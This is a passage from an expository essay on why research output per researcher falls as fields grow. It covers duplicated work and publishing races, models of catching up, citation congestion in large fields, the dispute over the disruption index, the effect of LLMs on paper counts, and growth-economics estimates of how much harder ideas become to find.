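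These figures allow a rough estimate of what λ would be if finished duplicates were the only loss. One project in each race would have been enough, so the other 1,668, or 2.5% of all projects, repeated a structure that another team had just solved. If the field doubled, the new teams chose from the same proteins, and the redundant share rose to 5%, the number of distinct structures would rise 1.95-fold, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.96.

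The true loss is larger, because these records leave out teams that gave up when a rival published and projects that only partly overlapped. Important problems also attract more teams. Clancy reports that papers on proteins with several independent discoverers received 26 citations within five years, compared with 17 for other proteins. But even if we count each redundant project as 1.5 ordinary ones, λ falls only to about 0.94. If λ is 0.5 or lower, most of the loss must come from something other than two teams finishing the same work.

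Paper counts can't show whether researchers duplicate one another's work, because two papers reporting the same result still count as two. The number of papers per author is roughly the same in large and small subfields, but there could still be a good deal of duplication.

### Races to publish first

Researchers overestimate both the risk of losing a race to publish and the citations they would lose. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who estimated on average a 27% chance that a rival would publish first after they had submitted their own paper. The rate in the archive's records was about 3%. The biologists also expected the losing paper to receive 59% fewer citations than the winner, but the real difference was 21%. Fear of losing a race can change how a field works. Merton blamed the emphasis on being first for secrecy in the early stages of research and for many premature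 publications.

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured the effect on quality. In their model, a team that spends longer on a protein produces a better structure but is more likely to lose the race. Important proteins attract more teams, so the model predicts that researchers will hurry most on those proteins. Hill and Stein tested this on 20,434 proteins whose structures nobody had previously deposited. To estimate each protein's importance, they predicted its citations from facts known in advance, such as the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They measured quality by the resolution of the X-ray data and by how well the finished structure fitted those data.

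They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th. The important proteins were about 60% more likely to be in a race, with a probability of about 10% instead of 6%. Teams finished work on them two and a half months sooner, when such work typically took 1.8 years, and the quality of the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Difficulty doesn't seem to fully explain why the structures of important proteins are of lower quality. When Hill and Stein allowed for the size and complexity of each molecule, the gap in quality shrank by only about 10%. They also looked at structural genomics groups, whose government-funded researchers aim to solve a wide variety of proteins and care less about publishing first. Only about 20% of these groups' structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other structures. Difficulty should affect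 both kinds of researcher equally, but quality fell less steeply with importance in the structural genomics groups. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, Hill and Stein randomly varied how much competition researchers expected. Those who expected more planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

Later teams eventually make up most of the lost quality, but they usually have to run a whole new experiment. Assuming each structure costs $120,000, Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. The range widens to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion if they also allow for uncertainty in the price. These are substantial sums next to the roughly $15 billion that all 128,876 crystal structures deposited by 2018 would have cost at $120,000 each.

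The number of rivals on each problem matters more here than the number of researchers in the field. If a field doubles and its members find twice as many problems worth working on, they have no more reason to hurry than before. The structural genomics groups also show that much of the loss comes from how science rewards people, which could change even if the field stayed the same size.

### Time spent catching up

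Even researchers who never compete have to keep up with one another. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) models this burden mathematically. Each of N researchers has a level of knowledge (0, 1, 2 and so on) and acts at random moments, on average once per unit of time. In the version with full information, everybody knows who is ahead. A researcher at the highest level innovates and moves up one level. Anyone below it copies a leader and moves straight to the highest level.

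When the number of researchers, N, is large, the frontier of knowledge advances at about √(2N/π) levels per unit of time. That is about 8 levels for 100 researchers and about 16 for 400. Four times as many researchers produce twice as much progress, so λ, the exponent on N, is 0.5.

The square root comes from the way a leading group forms after each breakthrough. At first only one person has the new knowledge. With 100 researchers, there is a 1% chance that this person acts next and makes another breakthrough. Otherwise someone else acts and catches up, so two people could now make the next breakthrough and the chance rises to 2%, then 3%, and so on. A breakthrough takes about 12.5 actions on average, so 100 actions per unit of time produce 8 breakthroughs. With 400 researchers, the chance starts at 0.25% and rises by 0.25 percentage points each time, so a breakthrough takes about 25 actions.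 The community acts four times as often but needs twice as many actions for each breakthrough, so it advances twice as fast.

Each breakthrough in a large community also leaves more researchers out of date. The share of all actions that are innovations, rather than catching up, falls from about 8% with 100 researchers to 4% with 400.

Nunn and colleagues also modelled a community in which nobody knows who is ahead or how much they know themselves. Each researcher spends a fixed share of the time innovating and the rest consulting colleagues at random, which helps only if the colleague knows more. Progress then has an upper limit, however many researchers join. In a community twice as large, twice as many people could consult someone who has just made a discovery, but each is half as likely to pick that person, so the discovery spreads from its discoverer no faster. The discoverer also wastes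 time consulting people who know less.

A lone researcher advances by 1 level per unit of time if they always innovate. The formulas of Nunn and colleagues imply that two researchers can reach about 1.06 if they spend 95% of their time innovating, and that no community, however large, can exceed about 1.44.

Nunn and colleagues show that no other rule for choosing when to innovate and whom to copy can beat the full-information version, so under their assumptions λ is at most about 0.5 in a large community. They note that this complicates the evidence from Bloom and colleagues that ideas are getting harder to find, because output per researcher in the model falls as the community grows even though each step is as easy as the last. If each level improves technology by the same percentage, λ is 0.5 and β is 0. They also note that their result appears to agree with a 2021 study by Johan Chu and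 James Evans, who found slower progress per researcher in larger fields.

The model's result depends heavily on its assumption that copying takes as long as innovating, although reading a paper takes far less time than doing the research for one. If copying is four times as fast as the model assumes, a large community moves twice as fast, and the square-root relationship still holds. But if copying is 1,000 times as fast as innovating, a field of 50 people can almost always catch up before the next breakthrough, and its returns are nearly constant. The square-root relationship appears only when the number of researchers is large compared with the ratio of copying speed to innovating speed.

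The model also puts all knowledge on a single line, with no specialisation. If 400 researchers divided into four independent lines of 100, each line would advance at a speed near 8, for a total of 32 instead of 16. Nunn and colleagues suspect that knowledge is more like a tree, in which one finding can lead to several others. A field that grew new branches as fast as it gained researchers could have constant returns, provided the new branches were as valuable as the old ones. Nunn and colleagues also suggest that some discoveries may require knowledge from several branches, which would presumably increase the time researchers spend catching up. The model leaves out this possibility and the networks through which researchers hear about one another's work.

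### Price's and Rescher's laws

Nunn and colleagues compare their square root with one that the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed in 1963. According to Price's law, the number of authors who write half of a field's papers is the square root of its total number of authors. In a field of 100 authors, the 10 most productive would write half the papers, and in a field of 10,000, the top 100 would.

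Output per author can be the same in both fields, so this doesn't imply that output grows with the square root of field size, as people sometimes assume. Suppose that both fields produce three papers per author. The top 10 authors in the small field then write 150 papers, or 15 each, and the top 100 in the large field write 15,000, or 150 each. The most productive authors are a smaller share of the large field, but each writes more. Nunn and colleagues suggest only tentatively that the leading group in their model, which also grows with √N, might correspond to Price's productive minority.

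Price's law has little support as a description of authors either. *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) traces it to a pattern that Alfred Lotka reported in 1926, in which the number of authors with n papers is proportional to 1/n². But the law follows from Lotka's pattern only if the most prolific authors in a large field write an enormous number of papers. If 10,000 authors followed the pattern and none wrote more than 100 papers, the top 750 or so would produce half the total, rather than the top 100 as Price's law predicts. *Price distribution. An exact formulation of Price's “square root law”* gives the law a precise statistical form and reports no empirical support for it as a model of how much authors publish.

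In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a more pessimistic law, in which routine results grow in proportion to a field's total output but first-rate results grow only with its logarithm. If a field's total output rises from 1,000 papers to 1 million, the base-10 logarithm rises from 3 to 6, so the number of first-rate results doubles. Total effort must then grow exponentially to produce a constant flow of first-rate results.

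This sounds like an extreme case of stepping on toes, but Rescher's law concerns the total effort over a field's history. If the number of first-rate results is proportional to the logarithm of that total, this year's flow is proportional to

this year's effort / all effort so far

Doubling this year's effort doubles this year's flow of first-rate results, so λ is 1. The slowdown comes entirely from the growing denominator. If each result improves technology by the same percentage, Rescher's law is the idea production function with λ = 1 and a constant r.

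Rescher's general pattern has held up better than Price's. Steady economic growth has required exponentially growing research effort. Nunn and colleagues also cite work on citation networks in which knowledge grows more slowly than exponentially, although the number of papers has grown exponentially for a century. The exact logarithmic relationship remains a conjecture because there is no agreed test of whether a result is first-rate. Even if the law is correct, it would not show that researchers duplicate one another's work, because it is compatible with a λ of 1.

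### Estimates of λ

Economists have tried to estimate λ directly by relating the production of knowledge to research effort across countries, industries and years. In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) combined these estimates in a meta-regression, a statistical analysis of why published results differ. The average was around 0.2. At that value, doubling research effort makes progress only 15% faster, and increasing it tenfold makes progress 58% faster.

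With r near 0.32 for the US economy, a λ of 0.2 implies a β of about 0.6 instead of 3.1, so crowding would explain much of the fall in output per researcher.

Growth economists usually assume higher values of λ. Bloom et al. and Jones set λ to 1 in their main calculations, and MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider 0.75. These values are assumptions rather than estimates, because λ is hard to estimate from records of steady growth.

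Some problems with the regressions probably push the estimates down. Official figures measure research effort poorly, and random errors in an input make its effect look smaller than it is. Sequeira and Neves found higher values in studies that used instrumental variables, a technique that can correct for such errors by predicting research effort from some other variable. They also found higher values in studies that measured research by labour. This makes sense if extra funding partly goes into higher salaries, which would increase spending without adding researchers. The estimates based on labour are more relevant to a question about field size.

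Estimates were also higher in studies that included international links and lower in those limited to rich countries. Estimates for single countries can understate what researchers contribute worldwide, as Jones's warning about Luxembourg and Singapore implies. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias, so the published estimates may not represent all the estimates economists have made.

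A value of 0.2 therefore seems too low for the headcount of a worldwide field, and a value of 1 seems too high for any field in which many teams work on the same problems. The published estimates do little to narrow that range.

### What parallel work is good for

Research funders in both the Soviet Union and the West were already worried about "wasteful duplication", a phrase Merton objected to. Even when three teams solve the same problem, funding all three may have been justified. Historians seldom know how many other teams tried and failed, and a funder that supported only one team might have chosen one of the failures. Merton accepted that duplication may be wasteful for routine problems, which any competent researcher can solve, but not for fundamental ones.

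The case for parallel work is even stronger in economists' models of patent races. Many of these models are memoryless, as Hill and Stein explain, which means that a team's chance of success at any moment depends on its current effort, not its past work. Suppose a single team would need 10 years on average to solve a problem. Ten independent teams would reach the first solution in one year on average, and 20 teams in six months. The total effort is 10 team-years in each case, so returns are exactly constant, even though 19 of the 20 teams lose the race. Duplicated effort therefore doesn't by itself push λ below 1.

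Adding teams brings diminishing returns when part of the work takes a fixed time. Suppose each team spends two years building equipment and then searches for an average of eight years before finding a solution. Ten teams would find the first solution after an average of 2.8 years, and 20 teams after 2.4 years. Doubling the number of teams makes the solution arrive only 17% faster, while total effort rises from 28 team-years to 48. This example also assumes that the teams are independent. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, adding more teams doesn't help.

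Each additional team also adds less insurance against failure. If each team has a 10% chance of ever solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% with 10 independent teams and 88% with 20, so doubling the number of teams raises the chance of success by about a third. Merton himself wanted funders to look for an optimal amount of redundancy, beyond which further teams would hardly improve the chance of a solution, and this presupposes diminishing returns on any single problem.

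Second discoveries also have some value. Merton pointed out that they help confirm a result and make other researchers more likely to notice it. In the races that Hill and Stein studied, the losing paper still received 44% of the pair's citations. Teams that lost before depositing their structures took 1.4 years longer to finish than those that lost after depositing. They used the time to add further structures and analyse what the protein does, so some of their effort went into new work. But a first confirmation is worth more than a fifth, so replication can't keep returns constant as more teams join the same problem.

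New researchers can avoid these losses by working on different problems, and there seem to be plenty. Clancy calculates that if an idea has a 2–3% chance each year of attracting another discoverer, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else publishes it within 20 years. When the First World War cut off scientists on opposing sides from one another's journals, their papers' topics became less similar, which suggests that both groups had more than enough problems to work on. The most promising ideas are more likely to be rediscovered. With a 10% annual chance of rediscovery, only 12% would remain undiscovered after 20 years, so another researcher who joins the search mostly makes the discovery happen sooner.

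λ therefore depends on how newcomers choose their problems. It could be close to 1 if they spread out across neglected questions of equal value, and well below 1 if they all pursue the few questions that everyone considers important. Better information about who is working on what could reduce the overlap, among people or among AI agents, which Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima (2026), in *MACC*, expect to repeat one another's experiments unless they share intermediate results. Researchers who fear losing a race have a strong reason to withhold exactly that information.

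## The case that large fields stop taking up new ideas

Even if researchers all worked on different problems and shared every result, their field could still progress slowly if nobody had time to read the results. A discovery helps a field only once others notice it and build on it. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that this becomes less likely as a field grows. They measure a field's size by the number of papers it publishes in a year, not by its number of researchers.

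### How a flood of papers could slow a field

The argument is that a referee who faces hundreds of new papers, rather than a few, cannot judge each on its merits. The referee has to rely on shortcuts, usually asking how a paper relates to well-known work. A paper with an unfamiliar idea is then less likely to get published, read or cited. Authors respond by presenting their work as an extension of famous papers, so even original research adds citations to the canon, the small set of papers that everyone in the field knows.

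New ideas also compete for readers. An idea needs time to pass from one reader to another, and in a busy field newer papers may draw readers away before it has spread. Chu and Evans compare a field to a pile of sand. A single grain can set off an avalanche across the whole pile when grains fall slowly, but when they fall quickly, many small avalanches interfere with one another and none gets far.

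If this is right, even an original paper takes up attention that colleagues' papers need. The immediate returns to research effort, λ, could then be below 1 even if no researchers duplicated each other's work.

### Citations in small and large fields

Chu and Evans tested their argument on the Web of Science, a commercial database of scientific publications. They used about 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and 1.8 billion citations, divided into 241 subjects. Each observation is one subject in one year.

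Citations are distributed more unequally in larger fields. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of the field's citations and the least-cited half received 43.7%. At 100,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 16.7% and the least-cited half received slightly more than 20%.

The ranking of the most-cited papers also changes less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans measured the correlation between the ranking of each field's top 50 papers and their ranking the next year, which is 1 if the order stays the same and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The predicted correlation is 0.25 for a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. In the largest fields, papers in the top 1% get as many citations each year as the year before. Citations to papers just below them fall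 by about 17% a year, and citations to those below the top 5% fall by close to a quarter.

A new paper is less likely ever to reach the top 0.1% most-cited in its field if many others are published in the field that year. The few that do so in a large field get there very quickly. A regression on papers from 1980 predicts a median of nine years to reach the top 0.1% in a field with 1,000 papers a year, and less than one year in a field with 100,000. Chu and Evans conclude that researchers in large fields no longer discover important papers gradually, by following references from one paper to the next.

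Some of these patterns would appear even if readers behaved identically in small and large fields, because small citation counts fluctuate more in proportion to their size. Suppose two papers in a small field typically receive 10 and 12 citations a year. Chance would put the first paper ahead in about 30% of years. In a field 100 times as large, they might receive 1,000 and 1,200 citations, and their order would almost never change, even though readers were just as open to new work.

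Low citation counts also limit inequality. If the bottom half of engineering papers received 43.7% of citations and the top 1% received 8.6%, the papers in between received 47.7%, hardly more per paper than the bottom half. Almost all the papers must have had very similar counts, presumably one or two citations each. Inequality could rise only once papers received more citations on average.

### Separating size from age

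Fields usually grow as they get older, so age could explain what looks like an effect of size. Chu and Evans consider that a young field may explore several directions until it finds a productive set of ideas, which then attracts more researchers. In that case, a stable canon would cause growth rather than result from it. They acknowledge that they can't directly rule this out.

*Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* compares each subject with itself over time, allowing for the calendar year. In this comparison, publishing 10 times as many papers raised the correlation between successive top-50 rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The simple comparison gives an increase of 0.49 for 100 times as many papers, or about 0.25 for each tenfold increase, so only a little over a third of the association remains when each subject is compared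 with itself.

Size and time are less closely linked in some fields than in others. In biochemistry and molecular biology, the correlation between the number of papers and the year was only 0.32, but years with more papers still had the expected citation patterns. This makes it less likely that a field's age fully explains these patterns, but it doesn't show why a field grew. A discovery that settles a field's main questions may also attract many newcomers, and the canon would then become more stable as the field expanded, regardless of the year.

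A further test followed individual authors in electrical and electronic engineering. When the field was 10 times as large, a citation by the same author was about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 0.1%. The field's current size had 16 to 30 times as much influence as its size when the author first published. Experienced researchers therefore changed their citing habits as the field grew, which fits the idea that they were short of time.

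### The disruption index

Chu and Evans also wanted to know whether new papers replace older ideas or extend them. They used the disruption index, or CD index, which sorts later papers into three groups. N_F is the number that cite the paper in question but none of its references. N_B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references. N_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. The index is

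CD = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

The disruption index measures how far a new paper displaces the work it cites. The reasoning is that researchers stop citing older work once a new paper has made it obsolete. The index runs from −1 to 1, and analysts usually count citations over five years. Suppose that in this time 8 papers cite a new paper but none of its references, 2 cite both the paper and one of its references, and 10 cite only the references. The index is (8 − 2)/20, or 0.3. If all 10 papers that cite the new paper had also cited one of its references, the index would be −10/20, or −0.5.

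An important paper can have a low score. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, while Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper on calculating electronic structure scores −0.22. Both led to Nobel prizes, but Kohn and Sham's paper made the theorems it used more useful instead of replacing them.

The first three columns below come from Chu and Evans, and the last follows from them.

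| Papers in the field that year | Share with an index above 0 | Share among the most disruptive 5% of all papers | Number among the most disruptive 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

The share of disruptive papers falls steeply as fields grow, but their number still rises. A field with 100 times as many papers has about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, which corresponds to a scaling exponent of about 0.42. The exponent is about 0.61 for the first tenfold increase and 0.22 for the second. Taken at face value, these are strongly diminishing returns per paper. However, an index of only 0.026 is enough to put a paper in the top 5%, so "highly disruptive" overstates how disruptive some of these papers are.

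### Is science becoming less disruptive?

The same index became famous through a claim about time rather than field size. Park, Leahey and Funk analysed 45 million papers and 3.5 million patents in *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021; final version in *Nature*, 2023). Between 1945 and 2010, the average index fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. For patents on drugs and medicine, it fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010.

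The number of highly disruptive papers stayed almost constant while the total number of papers grew enormously. Park and colleagues attribute the decline in disruptiveness partly to researchers using a narrower range of earlier work. Authors increasingly cite their own papers, older papers and the most-cited 1% of papers, much as Chu and Evans would predict. But in one of Park and colleagues' regressions, papers in fields with a larger accumulated literature tended to be more disruptive, although patents in such fields tended to be less so.

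Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced much of the decline to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, N_B and N_R are both zero, so a single later citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. An error in plotting software had hidden about 970,000 papers with this score from a chart in the original study, although the main analysis included them. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers with this score that had no recorded references in another database, SciSciNet, and found that 93 did have references. References are missing more often for older papers, so old research looks more disruptive than it was. When they removed papers with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared.

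*Nature* published this critique in August 2026, together with a reply. VUB, the Brussels university that led the critique, reported that correcting the errors removes almost the entire decline. The published title makes the more cautious claim that the errors "can partially drive" the decline.

In an earlier version of their reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) object that 20% of the critics' matched sample is not research. That share includes editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which naturally have no references. Park and colleagues also looked up the critics' 100 papers in the Web of Science, the database behind the original study. It contained 48 of them and correctly recorded the references for 45. When they applied the critics' statistical model to their original data, the index still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010.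 They note that this is similar to the gap between an average paper, at 0.040, and a Nobel-winning paper, at 0.131.

The decline therefore seems real but much smaller than it first appeared. A fall of 0.082 is about a sixth of the original figure for the social sciences and less than a quarter of that for the physical sciences, though the model also adjusts for other changes, such as the number of references. The comparison with Nobel-winning papers could also suggest that the index is poor at recognising important work, since those papers score only 0.09 above average on a scale from −1 to 1.

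Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, pointed out that longer reference lists can lower the index, a problem that even complete data would not solve. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. In the example above, if reference lists grow and 3 of the 8 papers that cited only the new work now also cite one of its references, the index falls from 0.3 to 0, although the new work is just as influential. A single famous reference can also lower the index. If 990 papers instead of 10 cite the references but not the new work, the index falls from 0.3 to 0.006.

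Petersen and colleagues allowed for these changes in 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015. The remaining trend was negligible, with a slight rise in disruption after 2005. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) respond in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* that this period came after the steepest part of the decline, and that the analysis left out papers with fewer than 10 references, which may include some of the most disruptive. Park and colleagues also found a decline with a version of the index that omits N_R. Omitting N_R avoids the problem of the famous reference, but not the problem of authors adding older papers to longer reference lists.

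Citation inflation also matters for comparisons between fields. Dong and colleagues found that authors in larger subfields give more references. If their individual papers also have longer reference lists, large fields will have lower disruption scores even when their researchers are equally open to new ideas.

Wu and colleagues, three of whom wrote the *Nature* study, collected 105 studies of trends in disruption, and most reported a decline. Some used measures other than citations, such as the text of patents or the similarity of car models, so missing references are unlikely to explain every result. But trends in cars and patents are weak evidence of whether large research communities ignore new ideas.

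Researchers still dispute what the index measures. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, argue that its users overlook the many social reasons for citing a paper. Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, propose judging each index by whether it can identify papers that independent evidence shows to be disruptive, and do so better than a simple citation count. When they applied these and other tests, they found substantial limitations in several widely studied indices.

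### Stagnation or settled knowledge

A stable canon can be a sign of success. Chu and Evans themselves note that the most-cited paper in molecular biology dates from 1976 and has held first place every year since 1982. Yet few people would call molecular biology stagnant. The paper describes a quick way to measure the amount of protein in a sample, and biologists cite it because they use the method. Replacing the method every few years would increase turnover among the most-cited papers without necessarily improving the biology.

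Chu and Evans reply that research productivity is falling, citing Bloom and colleagues, and ask whether fields might be missing better ideas because researchers are stuck in overworked areas. But duplication and harder problems could also explain the fall. We can't tell from citations whether a field has found the right foundations or can't move on from the wrong ones. To find out, we need evidence that good ideas went unread, or a measure of what the field can do, such as how well its methods perform.

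### Congestion in machine learning

Machine learning is large enough for these worries to apply. Its researchers publish mainly through annual conferences, and the best known are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. NeurIPS received 3,240 submissions in 2017 and 21,575 in 2025, nearly seven times as many. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, counted 7,243 submissions and about 28,000 referee reports for ICLR in 2024, or almost four reports per paper. At that rate, NeurIPS would have needed more than 80,000 reports in 2025.

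Peer review can grow with the field, because each new author can also act as a referee. But the reviewing load per person rises if each researcher writes more papers, and reviews may get worse if many referees are beginners. Reading is harder to scale, because when a field doubles, each member has twice as many papers to choose from and no more time to read them.

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, seem to increase the number of papers per researcher. Kusumegi and colleagues examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024 and identified probable LLM use from the wording of abstracts. After authors started using LLMs, they posted about 36% more papers than similar non-users on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, and 53% more on the biology site bioRxiv. These estimates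 exclude the core areas of AI so that that field's rapid growth would not distort them.

The figures may overstate the effect. An author counts as a user from the first paper that looks LLM-assisted, and an author in a productive period has more chances to write such a paper. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) examines this selection problem and defends the link. The current effect could be larger, because LLMs have improved greatly since mid-2024.

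If a whole field wrote 36% more papers, the estimate from the supplement to Chu and Evans implies that the correlation between successive top-50 rankings would rise by only about 0.01. The greater danger may be to peer review. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in papers written without LLM assistance, but with a lower chance in LLM-assisted papers. Referees' scores at ICLR followed the same pattern. Polished prose no longer indicates careful work, and referees who can't use it as a guide may rely more on the reputation of the authors or their institution. That would make it harder for unknown researchers to get attention for a new idea.

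### Are topics narrowing?

Klinger and colleagues asked in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) whether the AI field was concentrating on too few approaches. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues later compared the vocabulary of pairs of papers in five disciplines from 2015 to 2025, in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026). Papers in computer science as a whole became steadily more similar, while those in physics and mathematics did not. The trend began well before ChatGPT and slowed slightly after 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues examined the most common terms and attributed the trend to researchers converging on deep learning and generative AI.

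Part of the convergence may be in format. Biomedical papers also seemed to become more alike, but much of that change disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed standard phrases about licences and authors' contributions. They made no such correction for computer science, where the layout of papers was also changing. For example, the share of papers with a section on experiments rose from 31% to 59%.

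AI may also be narrowing the sciences that use it. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), later published in *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues searched 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences for research that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a language model to place each paper in an abstract space where papers on similar subjects were close together. Samples of papers that used AI covered 4.63% less of this space than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI study were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which Hao and colleagues interpret as a sign of more overlapping work.

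The narrowing is small, and some of it is probably unavoidable. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and papers that share a family of methods are likely to resemble one another more than papers that don't. Hao and colleagues also found that AI research concentrates where data are plentiful. They excluded computer science and mathematics, so their results don't show whether machine learning is narrowing.

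Studies of LLMs as aids to reading and writing suggest the opposite. Researchers in Kusumegi and colleagues' data cited slightly newer and less famous work after they began using LLMs. In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4% in 2022 to 35.5% in 2025, and papers in the major fields became less concentrated on a few topics. The scientists whose writing showed the most signs of AI were already more adventurous before 2023, so Zheng and colleagues don't claim that LLMs caused the change.

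These findings are compatible because the tools do different things. A neural network that analyses data is most useful where large datasets exist, so it draws researchers towards the same data-rich topics. A chatbot that explains unfamiliar terms makes it easier to enter a new field or find an obscure paper. The shortage of attention that Chu and Evans describe depends on how much people can read, so AI systems that search and summarise well could relieve it even as they add to the number of papers.

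### The rapid spread of deep learning

Deep learning fits the theory poorly. In 2012 a neural network with many layers won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Within a few years such networks had displaced older methods across much of machine learning, while the field was expanding rapidly. One study in the inventory by Wu and colleagues found that AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, even though reference lists in computer science were getting longer, which should have lowered the index. Another study there found that AI patents became less disruptive over the two decades to 2020. The evidence on disruption is therefore mixed, but researchers clearly took up the central new idea.

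A defender of Chu and Evans could reply that deep learning was unusually easy to check. A contest with a public dataset gives every method a score, and a large improvement is obvious even to people who haven't read the papers. Other teams can download the code and test it on their own problems. Under these conditions, a new idea doesn't have to spread gradually from reader to reader. Its success fits the finding that papers in large fields reach the top quickly or not at all.

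The earlier history of neural networks supports this reply, but it also weakens the case against large fields. Researchers had published the basic training method, backpropagation, by the 1980s, yet neural networks then spent long periods out of favour, even though the field was much smaller. Having fewer papers to read did not lead researchers to adopt them; they did so later because of large datasets, faster chips and a public test. If ease of checking matters this much, congestion should most harm ideas whose advantages take years to appear or that no standard test measures. If a method beats existing systems only after long refinement, or only with more computing power than its inventors can afford, they have no winning score to show a busy referee.

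## The case that ideas get harder to find as a field advances

Duplication and congestion both depend on how many people are working at the same time. Growth economists usually argue instead that output per researcher falls because each advance makes the next one harder, so a field needs more and more people just to keep improving at the same percentage rate. In the idea production function, this means the difficulty parameter, β, is above zero. On this view, extra researchers speed up progress for a while and raise the level a technology reaches, but a permanent increase in their number doesn't make progress permanently faster.

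### Romer's prediction and Jones's reply

In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), Romer described an economy in which companies pay for research because they can profit from the resulting ideas. In his model, technology grows at a rate proportional to the amount of human capital, or skilled labour, used in research. Romer concluded that a large population is not enough to produce growth, because growth depends on how much skilled labour does research. If a country doubled its research workforce and kept it at the new size, its technology would improve twice as fast forever.

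In Romer's model, a fixed number of researchers can sustain constant percentage growth, but this result depends on exactly how much old ideas help researchers find new ones. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, writes the number of new ideas per researcher as proportional to A^φ, where A is the stock of existing ideas. Romer's model requires φ to be exactly 1, so that a researcher with twice as many ideas to build on finds twice as many new ones. If φ is 0.9, the researcher finds only 87% more, and a team of fixed size can't keep percentage growth constant.

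The post-war record was strong evidence against Romer's version. Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of American scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s. If growth is proportional to the number of researchers, it should have risen from 2% a year to 10%. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) puts growth in US income per person at 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95% from 1950 to 1994. Growth slowed during the later period, from 2.20% in the 1950s and 1960s to 1.74% after 1970. Some other force could have held growth back, but it would have had to strengthen in step with the research workforce for 40 years.

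Jones instead assumed that φ is less than 1, so that steady growth depends on how fast the research workforce grows, not on how large it is. Kremer's evidence from before the twentieth century is consistent with both models.

### How to count researchers with a price index

National totals could hide what happens in particular technologies, so Bloom and colleagues (2020) looked at individual technologies separately. They defined research productivity as a technology's percentage growth divided by the number of researchers working on it. If Romer was right, this ratio should stay constant.

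Companies and governments usually report what they spend on research, not how many people work on each product. Bloom and colleagues therefore divided spending by the average income of men with at least four years of college. If that average is $100,000, $200 million of spending counts as 2,000 effective researchers, even if some of the money buys equipment.

Adjusting research spending for consumer prices rather than wages would create a false decline in measured research productivity. Suppose a country keeps the same number of researchers while wages double after inflation. Its research spending also doubles, so adjusting for prices would show twice the research effort. Dividing by wages correctly shows no change.

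The measure of spending for the whole US economy is broad, covering all investment in "intellectual property products", which includes software, music, books and films as well as R&D. This breadth seems to matter little, since Bloom and colleagues report in the online appendix that a count of full-time-equivalent US researchers follows a very similar path. They also counted researchers across the rich countries of the OECD, where the total has risen 3.4-fold since 1981.

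### Chips, crops, medicines and companies

Research effort in the US economy rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, while research productivity, measured as productivity growth divided by research effort, fell by a factor of 41. Productivity growth slowed by less than a factor of two, so most of the fall comes from the increase in effort. Bloom and colleagues calculate that the US has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

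Computer chips provide the cleanest case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a regularity known as Moore's law, while research effort rose 18-fold. To get an annual rate, we can divide the natural logarithm of 18, which is 2.89, by 43 years, giving 6.7%. Doubling every two years is equivalent to continuous growth of 34.7% a year. Since growth was steady, research productivity must have fallen as fast as effort rose, so if λ is 1,

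β = 6.7 / 34.7 = 0.19

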